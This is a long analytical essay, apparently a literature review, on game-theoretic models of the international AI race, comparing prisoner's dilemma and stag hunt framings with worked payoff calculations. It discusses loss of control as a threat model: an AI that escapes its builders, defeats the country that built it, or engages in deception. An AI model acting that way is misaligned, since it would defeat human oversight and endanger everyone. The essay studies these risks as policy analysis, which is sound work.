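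Whether inspectors could check such a cap depends on how isolated the work is. The task looks more like nuclear inspection if only a few very large sites can train the most capable systems and do little else, and more like the satellite talks if those sites also serve banks, hospitals and the army. Some later writers on the AI race argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell from ordinary AI work, which would take it out of the dead zone.

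For technologies that remain there, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing on what states may do with them rather than on what they may build. States can often see an attack more easily than a capability. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. For AI, such an agreement would help with misuse by armies, but it would offer little protection if building the system were itself the danger.

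## 2016 to early 2026: the AI race as prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Vaynman and Volpe asked whether governments could check that others were complying with a limit on AI. But a government must first want such a limit, and many writers on AI doubted that any would. They thought each country or company would gain by racing no matter what its rivals did.

### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner that chose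 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity towards that rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 race, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both are completely safe. But if B is completely safe, A does better by cutting its own safety from 1 to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning to 67 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54. B has the same reason to cut its safety. In equilibrium both choose 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. As in the prisoner's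 dilemma, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each would then gain by being a little less careful.

With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is

μ / (*en*),

or 1 if that is smaller. More enmity makes winning matter more, so teams cut more. More teams also make things worse. Cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, but the boost to its chance of winning is the same however many rivals it has. A higher μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking, so skimping on safety brings less advantage.

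Knowing more about capabilities also raised the danger. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

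A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. Adding teams can sometimes make the race safer. If μ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

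This complicates the hope that openness will support an agreement. An agreement requires evidence that the rival has stopped, but an inspector who can confirm that will often also learn how close the rival is to finishing, which is the dangerous information here. Inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's account similarly learn things that help plan an attack.

The model is less useful for judging restraint because no team in it can stop. Somebody always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully to do it. The result also depends on hostility between the teams, since a team that doesn't care who wins has nothing to gain by cutting safety.

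### A prize worth racing for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about states in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", which he compared to that of nuclear weapons. He thought the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human cognitive work. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first.

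A decisive advantage makes winning alone more attractive, which raises T, and losing more frightening, which lowers S. Only raising T can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering S raises the critical belief, as it did for Jervis's starving hunter, but each side still prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, one has to show that Washington would rather race alone than see both countries stop, not just that American restraint would be disastrous if China raced.

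*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity as a whole. Overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country does best by taking more than its share. Over time they become more like stag hunts, because damage builds up, countries can punish one another in later rounds, and cheating is less profitable once the sea is overfished.

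The author expects none of this to happen with AGI. AI capabilities don't wear out with use, and an early lead may grow or become permanent. Rivals can't easily see a lead or a failure of control inside someone else's laboratory the way they can see a fishery collapse. Mutual restraint would therefore be best for humanity, scoring 4, but would score only 3 for each player, because each could still get a 4 by racing alone.

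Nuclear weapons are an obvious counterexample, since the superpowers managed some cooperation over them despite equally high stakes. The author replies that a country hit by a nuclear strike can retaliate, but one that lost the race to a controlled superintelligence probably couldn't. Other countries can also detect nuclear tests, and diplomats had decades to build agreements around nuclear weapons. The risk of one's own AI causing a disaster is a weaker deterrent than retaliation because people disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

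This is a good account of why a prisoner's dilemma over AGI would be hard to escape, but the author assumes the payoffs, and admits this in a section on the "escape hatch". Racing alone is worth a 4 only if the racer can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely. If the racer would probably lose control, its payoff is closer to 1 and the game becomes a stag hunt. The author adds that players will keep racing as long as they believe in the prize, even if it isn't real. Convincing evidence that developers can't control powerful systems could therefore change the game, provided each side knew that the other had seen it.

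Writers still describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained the term by saying that no lab could risk stopping alone, which is equally true in a stag hunt.

### Handing the lead to China

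James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the political version of the argument in 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on why states might want a pause, quotes his warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI in late 2022.

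If only the United States paused, he would probably be right about the advantage. But pausing while a rival races is a mistake in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because S is below P in each. His warning is a good reason not to pause alone, but it has little bearing on a pause that binds both countries, unless China could cheat without getting caught.

Pethokoukis doubts that a joint pause is achievable, but mostly for other reasons. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he lists the failure to regulate social media, AI's benefits, political polarisation, the Trump administration's limited ability to carry out a major governance effort, and competition with China. Only the last of these is mainly about China, and the others would make restraint difficult even if Beijing had already agreed to it. (By then he had begun to think that fear of self-improving AI might bring about a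 slowdown after all.)

### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race that was played in 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams decide what policies to pursue and how to divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game, another roll decides whether it is safe.

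Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Companies often told governments how much safety mattered while neglecting it themselves. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to.

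In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the other from finishing, which made the facilitators more worried about war. They also came to think that a good ending usually required an agreement that whoever got there first would respect the other side's independence. Such a promise raises the payoff S by making it less terrible to come second, but they could see no easy way to make the winner keep it.

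The games that went best often included a pause before AGI, or governments that set aside their rivalry early. The facilitators thought the pause was helpful but perhaps less realistic.

The cheating is not evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because a team that secretly broke an agreement might have wanted to win whatever the others did, or might have expected them to break it too. To find out which, the facilitators would have had to assure a team that everyone else had complied and see whether it still cheated. The rules also pushed players towards racing, because each team had its own conditions for victory and nobody could punish a team that cheated on the last turn.

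The study has other limitations. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They filled out a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and give most of their findings as impressions rather than counts. Most players came from Europe and North America, including those who played Chinese leaders. The facilitators noticed that players usually made the Chinese government more consistent and more careful about safety than the American one, but that may reflect the players more than Beijing. The games are better for suggesting how a race might go wrong, for instance through a desperate attack by the side that is behind, than for measuring how governments rank the outcomes.

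### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used the possibility of such an attack as one of their main arguments against racing. They accepted the assumptions that make racing seem necessary and argued that the same assumptions make it self-defeating.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene before it became decisive. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state could dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second assumption is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either assumption is true. They argue only that people who believe both have good reason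 not to race.

If both are true, they expect three dangers.

One danger is war. China and Russia would see an American project that could neutralise their nuclear weapons as a threat to their existence. Before it was finished, they might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't realise what superintelligence could do, if it hid the project, or if its rivals thought they were going to win. But rivals who didn't understand the technology wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to beat them. The project would probably be too big to hide. And if its rivals thought they could win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful. Spying makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if rivals can steal the system, and they have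 more reason to attack if they can't.

Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain a system that acts in ways they didn't intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. But an AI that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the country that built it. A sudden advantage also implies very fast progress, perhaps because AI systems were improving themselves, which would leave developers the least time to work out how to control them.

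Finally, even if the system did what it was told, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power at home. A race meant to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States. The danger is less clear for Beijing, because a Chinese leader who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power, though he might also fear whoever ran the project for him.

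Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think restraint is the best reply to restraint. If China stopped and the United States raced anyway, the United States would risk an attack, an uncontrollable system and a coup to protect itself from a superintelligence that China wasn't building. If China didn't stop, the United States would again have to fear Chinese domination, and racing might be the lesser evil. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

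Their conclusions about verification and enforcement follow from this. Because a state in a trust dilemma cheats only if it thinks the other side is cheating, inspection has to produce enough confidence, not certainty, and they think inspection can do this. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further checks.

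Katzke and Futerman also used Vaynman and Volpe's framework, but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary AI work. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspecting for it should expose fewer other secrets, especially if governments keep the largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites or use much less computing power. The treaty they want would cover projects that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, but companies already sell such systems. If a superintelligence grew out of the next version of a commercial product, inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary project had become a forbidden one.

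On enforcement, Katzke and Futerman reject the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They argue that the prospect of war might be enforcement enough once leaders understood it. But this isn't so different from Yudkowsky's proposal. Although their treaty leaves out the threat, their argument still relies on states believing that others might attack them if they broke the agreement.

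### How much trust a trust dilemma needs

They claim that mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other, and that a modest amount of trust is enough. The three dangers support the first claim much better than the second.

Their illustration of the trust dilemma has these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

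If A's payoff comes first, as is usual, A gets 2 by holding back against a racer and only 1 by racing. The game would then be harmony, in which restraint is best whatever the other player does. That contradicts their own statement that if one player races, it is better for the other to race too. The table fits that statement if B's payoff comes first. Then R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the critical belief is (1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)), or 1/9. A government would do best to hold back if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was greater than 1/9.

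Elsewhere they give an example that requires far more trust. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence that either escapes control or leaves the United States at China's mercy. They count these outcomes as equally bad, which amounts to an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A government that cares only about survival will therefore build superintelligence, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent one.

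To compare this with the table, let survival be worth 1 and ruin 0. Mutual restraint is worth 1. Racing is worth 0.9 whether or not China races, because the United States is about to get there first. Holding back while China builds is worth 0. The critical belief is

(0.9 − 0) / ((1 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0)) = 0.9.

Washington must be 90 percent sure that Beijing will hold back. In the example it is only 80 percent sure, so it races.

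The two results differ because the losses from a wrong choice differ. In the table, a state loses 8 by racing against a restrained rival and only 1 by holding back against a racer. In the example, those losses are 0.1 and 0.9. Both are stag hunts, but the table describes a race that would be almost as bad for the winner as for the loser. For a state that is sure to finish first, as in the example, the critical belief is 1 minus the chance that racing would ruin it, so a critical belief of 1/9 would require a race that ruined even the winner about 89 percent of the time.

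*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, correctly argues that the worse the consequences of racing, the more imperfection in verification states will tolerate. It also says the analysis holds if the danger is merely "non-negligible", but that is true only of the claim that the game is a stag hunt. If the danger is 10 percent, a state can tolerate very little doubt about its rival's restraint.

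Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, and inspectors find nothing. If the inspectors would have caught 80 percent of cheating, the government can be 83 percent confident that the rival is complying. If the critical belief is 90 percent, that isn't enough, and the government needs inspectors who would catch about 89 percent. If the critical belief is 1/9, it doesn't need inspectors.

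Katzke and Futerman can reply that loss of control is only one of their three dangers. Suppose each danger, including war, would ruin one racer in five. A racer would then escape all three about 51 percent of the time, and a state sure to finish first would need to be about 51 percent confident that its rival would hold back. So their case for tolerating weak verification depends heavily on whether leaders take war and the danger to domestic politics seriously, as well as loss of control.

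The critical belief also depends on which country is ahead. If each country would win a mutual race half the time, P would fall to 0.45 and the critical belief to 82 percent. For a country that would win only one time in ten, the critical belief would be 47 percent. The country that is behind gives up less by trusting its rival, because it would probably lose a race anyway. An agreement might therefore have to reassure the leader, usually taken to be the United States, more than its rival.

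Verification could also help by giving warning early enough to respond. If the United States could notice Chinese cheating, restart its own programme and come through safely four times in five, S would rise from 0 to 0.8, and the critical belief would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent. But the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume would have to arrive suddenly, leaving less time to catch up after a warning.

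They also suggest that two rational governments might hardly need verification, because each would know the other had no reason to cheat. This repeats Stein's mistake about assurance games, since rational governments can still doubt that they are trusted.

### What winning is worth

The argument so far assumes that each government wants only to survive. Kydd called such governments security seekers, and two of them always face a stag hunt if racing carries any risk. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals might reason differently. Katzke and Futerman say that advocates of racing want protection rather than hegemony, but also quote Amodei hoping for an "eternal 1991", meaning lasting supremacy like that of the United States after the Soviet collapse.

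Keep security worth 1 and ruin worth 0, but let winning the race safely be worth 1 + *G*, so that *G* is the extra value of coming out on top. Suppose that the countries are evenly matched, and that the loser of a race is always ruined. The game then depends on *G* and on the chance that superintelligence would also ruin the winner:

| Extra value of winning (*G*) | 10% chance that the winner is ruined | 50% chance that the winner is ruined |
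|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stag hunt; needs 82% confidence | Stag hunt; needs 33% |
| 0.1 | Stag hunt; needs 98% | Stag hunt; needs 38% |
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt; needs 60% |
| 1.5 | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a 10 percent risk, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *G* exceeds 1/9. If winning is attractive enough, the game becomes a deadlock.

To someone who thinks ruin would be far worse than victory would be good, even a very small risk of ruin can make the race a stag hunt. If ruin were a hundred times as bad as victory was good, the dividing line would be a risk of roughly 1 percent. Just above that line, though, a stag hunt is barely better than a prisoner's dilemma. At a 2 percent risk, each side would need to be 98 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Arguing over which game the race is can therefore distract from the harder question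 of whether governments could ever be confident enough in each other.

None of these numbers measures what leaders believe. They do show that settling the argument would require knowing how dangerous leaders think racing is and how much they expect to gain from winning beyond safety.

### A stag hunt without a pause

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong also compared AI to a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They were writing after Donald Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. His critics accused him of selling out national security.

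Babic and Wong argued that a race is a contest for something that only one side can have. Their example is the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. AI models are different, because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. Anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released openly. A company can exclude people, as OpenAI excluded Chinese users, but it doesn't have to. They call this combination a stag hunt, in which countries gain more by working together than alone.

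They offer no payoffs, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the nature of the goods. Whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how each side ranks the outcomes, and a country could gain from sharing AI models but gain even more by keeping its best ones to itself. Their reasoning is most convincing for commercial uses, but Aschenbrenner was worried about military superiority, which only one side can have.

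Still, Babic and Wong are right that the two countries have common interests that don't depend on superintelligence. They mention avoiding unwanted escalation, reckless use of AI in conflicts, and problems such as AI deception and lost jobs. They want multilateral institutions that can monitor and settle disputes, with a role for middle powers such as France, India and Saudi Arabia. For them, the stag is preventing mistakes and gaining from commercial AI developed for the public's benefit. Washington and Beijing could cooperate on all of that without either slowing down.

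## 2025 to mid-2026: models that show when each game applies

Babic and Wong called AI a stag hunt without putting a value on any outcome. From 2025, several researchers built models that derive the payoffs from a few quantities, such as the value of arriving first and the damage a disaster would do. Nobody can measure those quantities, but the models show how large each would have to be for a given game to apply.

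### RAND's dividing line

Despite the title of their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues don't claim that the race to AGI is always a prisoner's dilemma. In their basic model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from managing risk. They assume that one of the two will build AGI, so holding back means building it more carefully rather than stopping.

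The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. (In this model A and B are amounts, not players.) If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than 1/2. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. The payoffs are therefore

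R = (A + B) / 2

T = (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*

P = (A + B) / 2 − *c*

S = *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c*.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.3:

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 1** | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| ***c* = 3** | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

A country that races alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the country gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. In general the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and a stag hunt if it is less than *c*.

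The same quantity gives the critical belief. P − S is equal to the gain from racing, and R − T is equal to *c* minus that gain, so the two add up to *c*:

critical belief = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) / *c*.

With a cost of *c* = 3, each country needs a 53 percent chance (1.6 / 3) that the other will hold back before it does so itself. The game becomes a stag hunt once *c* passes 1.6, but just above that point each country must be almost certain that the other will hold back. An even chance is enough only when the cost reaches 3.2, and a one-in-ten chance only when it reaches 16.

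Sharing the benefits or improving safety methods can also lower the bar for restraint. Suppose *c* stays at 1 but the winner shares enough of the benefits to raise B from 2 to 6. The gain from racing falls to 0.8, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a critical belief of 80 percent. If B stays at 2 but better safety methods let careful developers move almost as fast, raising *x* to 0.45, the gain falls to 0.4 and the critical belief to 40 percent. If copying were so cheap that the second country did better than the first, nobody would have a reason to hurry. Abraham and colleagues mention that possibility but leave it out of the model.

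They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one government puts *c* at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried one races whatever the other does, and the more worried one races in response. They therefore stress common knowledge. Both governments have to believe the danger exceeds the prize, and each has to know that the other believes it.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter

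In RAND's model, a country does best to race if its rival races, however large *c* is. One racer is enough to cause the full loss *c*, so a country whose rival races bears that loss whether or not it races too. If *c* is 10, it gets −4 by racing and −5.6 by holding back, so it races, even though each country would have got 6 if neither had raced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this effect. Two rivals choose when to deploy AGI, the second to deploy gets almost nothing, and a failure ruins both. Because both rivals would bear the loss, it cancels out when each compares deploying with waiting. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", each side deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it lowers both rivals' expected payoffs without giving either a reason to wait. Tan also concludes that a smaller,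 earlier disaster wouldn't slow either rival.

This differs from RAND's result because the two start from different assumptions. Abraham and colleagues ask what countries would do before a race begins, while Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating. In RAND's model with *c* at 10, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 16 percent chance that its rival will. So a bigger shared danger doesn't sway a government that is certain its rival will race, but it strongly sways one with any real doubt. A frightening accident could matter for the same reason, if both governments saw it.

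Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Developers could face liability for unsafe deployment, set at no less than twice the loss that ruin would cause one side, because each developer otherwise ignores the harm to the other. Or the winner could share the prize, as when B rose to 6 in the RAND example. Liability might work on companies but not on Washington or Beijing, and the fine would have to take effect before deployment, since nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. Nobody could make the winner share the prize either, just as nobody could make the winner keep its promise in the simulated races.

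The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 1 and two racers lower it by 3, the payoffs are 6.6 for racing alone (T), 6 for mutual restraint (R), 3.4 for holding back alone (S) and 3 for mutual racing (P). The game is then chicken, because holding back alone is better than mutual racing. If one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 3 and two lower it by 6, the game is harmony.

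RAND's assumption that countries incur *c* whenever anyone races, even if the careful country gets there first, matters just as much. If disaster followed only when the racer won, a country could reduce the danger by staying careful and sometimes winning anyway. With the same A, B and *x*, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for *c* up to about 2.3, a stag hunt from there to about 5.3, and harmony beyond that. If countries feared disaster enough, they could then avoid a race without trusting each other.

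### Profits on the way to AGI

Governments and companies revise their plans as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let the choice repeat. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, in which case the countries collect interim returns from the AI they have and choose again. Once AGI arrives, they get the payoffs above and the game ends.

The paper does not specify the interim returns. Suppose they are 2 each if both countries hold back, 1 each if both race, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If neither country can change its pace, racing alone brings an extra 1 in every round before AGI. With *p* = 0.9, there are nine such rounds on average, for an extra 9 in total. In the stag hunt with *c* = 3, racing alone lowers a country's payoff by only 6 − 4.6 = 1.4 when AGI arrives. The interim profits therefore turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A long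 wait helps restraint in this version only if holding back yields at least as much as racing in the meantime.

Countries that can respond to each other do better. Suppose each follows the rule of holding back until the other races, then racing forever. The one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma at *c* = 1. With that *c*, the same interim returns and *p* = 0.9, keeping to the rule is worth 24 and breaking it about 16. With *p* = 0.3, keeping to it is worth 6.9 and breaking it 7.1. Keeping to the rule is worth more when *p* is above about 0.44.

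An agreement that holds while AGI is far away can therefore fail as AGI gets close, and a government that expects this has a reason to break the agreement earlier. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed for simplicity but say that it would probably change as knowledge builds up. The length of a round also matters, because it is how long one side can cheat before the other responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that delay directly.

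### Four worlds

Unlike RAND's model, which treats its two countries as equals, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country be ahead. Most of the researchers are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. The paper is a May 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

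Each country either races or pauses. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety level *s* is the chance that its superintelligence doesn't cause a catastrophe. It is 0.85 for a country that raced and 1 for one that paused. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either causes a catastrophe. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and C = 2 puts catastrophe twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. C can be as large as one likes here, whereas Armstrong and colleagues never made a disaster worse than losing to one's worst enemy.

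The expected payoff of a country with safety level *s*, facing a rival with safety level *s*′, is

chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + chance of losing × [*s*′(1 − W) − (1 − *s*′)C].

The chance of winning depends on the lead, Δ, and on σ, which sets how much luck matters. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses effectively adds 0.15 to a country's lead. If neither country leads and σ = 0.1, a country that races alone wins 82 percent of the time.

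Each country has two thresholds. Let *q* be its chance of losing when both make the same choice. It will pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ [W / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × *q* − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [*s*W / (1 − *s*)] × [e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1] × *q* − 1.

With W = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, these come to 5.18*q* − 1 and 19.73*q* − 1. For equal countries *q* is 1/2, so the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above 8.9 each country pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

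The stag hunt band includes both easy and hard cases. Under the payoff formula, the critical belief is 79 percent at C = 2, 48 percent at C = 3 and 20 percent at C = 5.

A lead changes the thresholds in opposite directions, because the leader has less to gain by cutting corners and the laggard has more:

| Lead | Chance the leader wins if both make the same choice | Both race | Stag hunt | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause, with no other equilibrium |
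|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.1, the laggard would win only 27 percent of the time if both paused but 62 percent if it raced alone, so it takes a worse catastrophe to deter it from racing. Once C passes 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause as well. The lead therefore makes a joint pause harder to start when C is moderate and easier when C is high. As the lead grows, the range of C in which trust matters shrinks, and it disappears at a lead of about 0.13.

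When the lead is larger than that, the game becomes what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. With a lead of 0.2, a laggard that races against a careful leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader still pauses, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add risk. The chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. An agreement would need to bind only the laggard, like the lopsided rules Stein expected when only one party is tempted.

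### What a pause means

These results depend heavily on what happens when both countries pause. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their formula someone still builds superintelligence, and the leader is more likely to win. A laggard that joins the moratorium will therefore probably still lose, only later. For the same reason, both countries race when C is 0, meaning that defeat and catastrophe are equally bad. Katzke and Futerman's example ranked them equally too, but it was a stag hunt because mutual restraint left both countries secure.

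Suppose instead that a joint pause really stops the work, leaving each country with its present position, worth 0.5, and that a country that pauses alone is sure to lose. Racing is then always the best reply to racing, so Safe Harmony and Subversion disappear. The game is a stag hunt whenever C is above 2.3, whoever is ahead, and the lead affects only how much trust each side needs. Take C = 3.5 and a lead of 0.1:

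| | Leader must be this sure of its rival | Laggard must be this sure of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing means building carefully** | 10% | 63% |
| **Pausing means stopping** | 78% | 57% |

Which government needs more reassurance therefore depends on the kind of restraint being negotiated. A safety standard that lets everyone keep developing AI mostly has to satisfy the country that is behind, while a freeze mostly has to satisfy the one that is ahead.

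The order of moves also matters. *pause from behind losing heroically*, a forum post whose author warns that the argument may contain a mistake, recommends that under certain conditions the laggard stop first and make its pause credible. The leader, no longer afraid of losing its place, can then be careful. Roussel and colleagues' payoffs support this in places, although it sounds like the opposite of Subversion. With a lead of 0.1 and C = 2, both countries race, and the laggard can expect −0.07. If it could bind itself to pause, the leader would pause too and the laggard would expect 0.27. But once the leader had paused, the laggard could get 0.34 by racing. It would therefore need a way to bind itself, such as giving up the chips it would need to race, and it would have to prefer a rival's victory to a catastrophe.

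Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal countries to 0.8 and 2.2, and they conclude that this uncertainty makes a pause more rational. But somebody always wins in the model, however large σ is, so σ really measures luck. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less. The model doesn't include the case of a government that doubts superintelligence will ever arrive, which would have less to gain by racing and less to fear from it.

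### A 15 percent risk and a rising fear

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a racer on surveys of AI researchers. They report that the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent, that between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of similarly grave outcomes, and that the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent in an older survey. They settle on 15 percent for the wider class of catastrophes.

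None of these surveys measured what the model needs, which is how much more dangerous superintelligence would be if countries raced for it than if they were careful. Researchers who see a 10 percent chance of disaster might expect much of that risk to remain after a pause, whereas the model gives a paused country no risk at all. The size of the figure matters too. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and gave the same boost in speed, equal countries would need C to be at least 6.8 before a joint pause could hold, instead of 1.6. (In the model as written, the boost shrinks along with the risk, and the threshold is 2.9.)

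The outcome depends on what leaders believe, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures. They also cite a statement two months later, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In polls from 2023, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Governments then held a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, set up AI safety institutes and, in May 2024, agreed to link them in a network.

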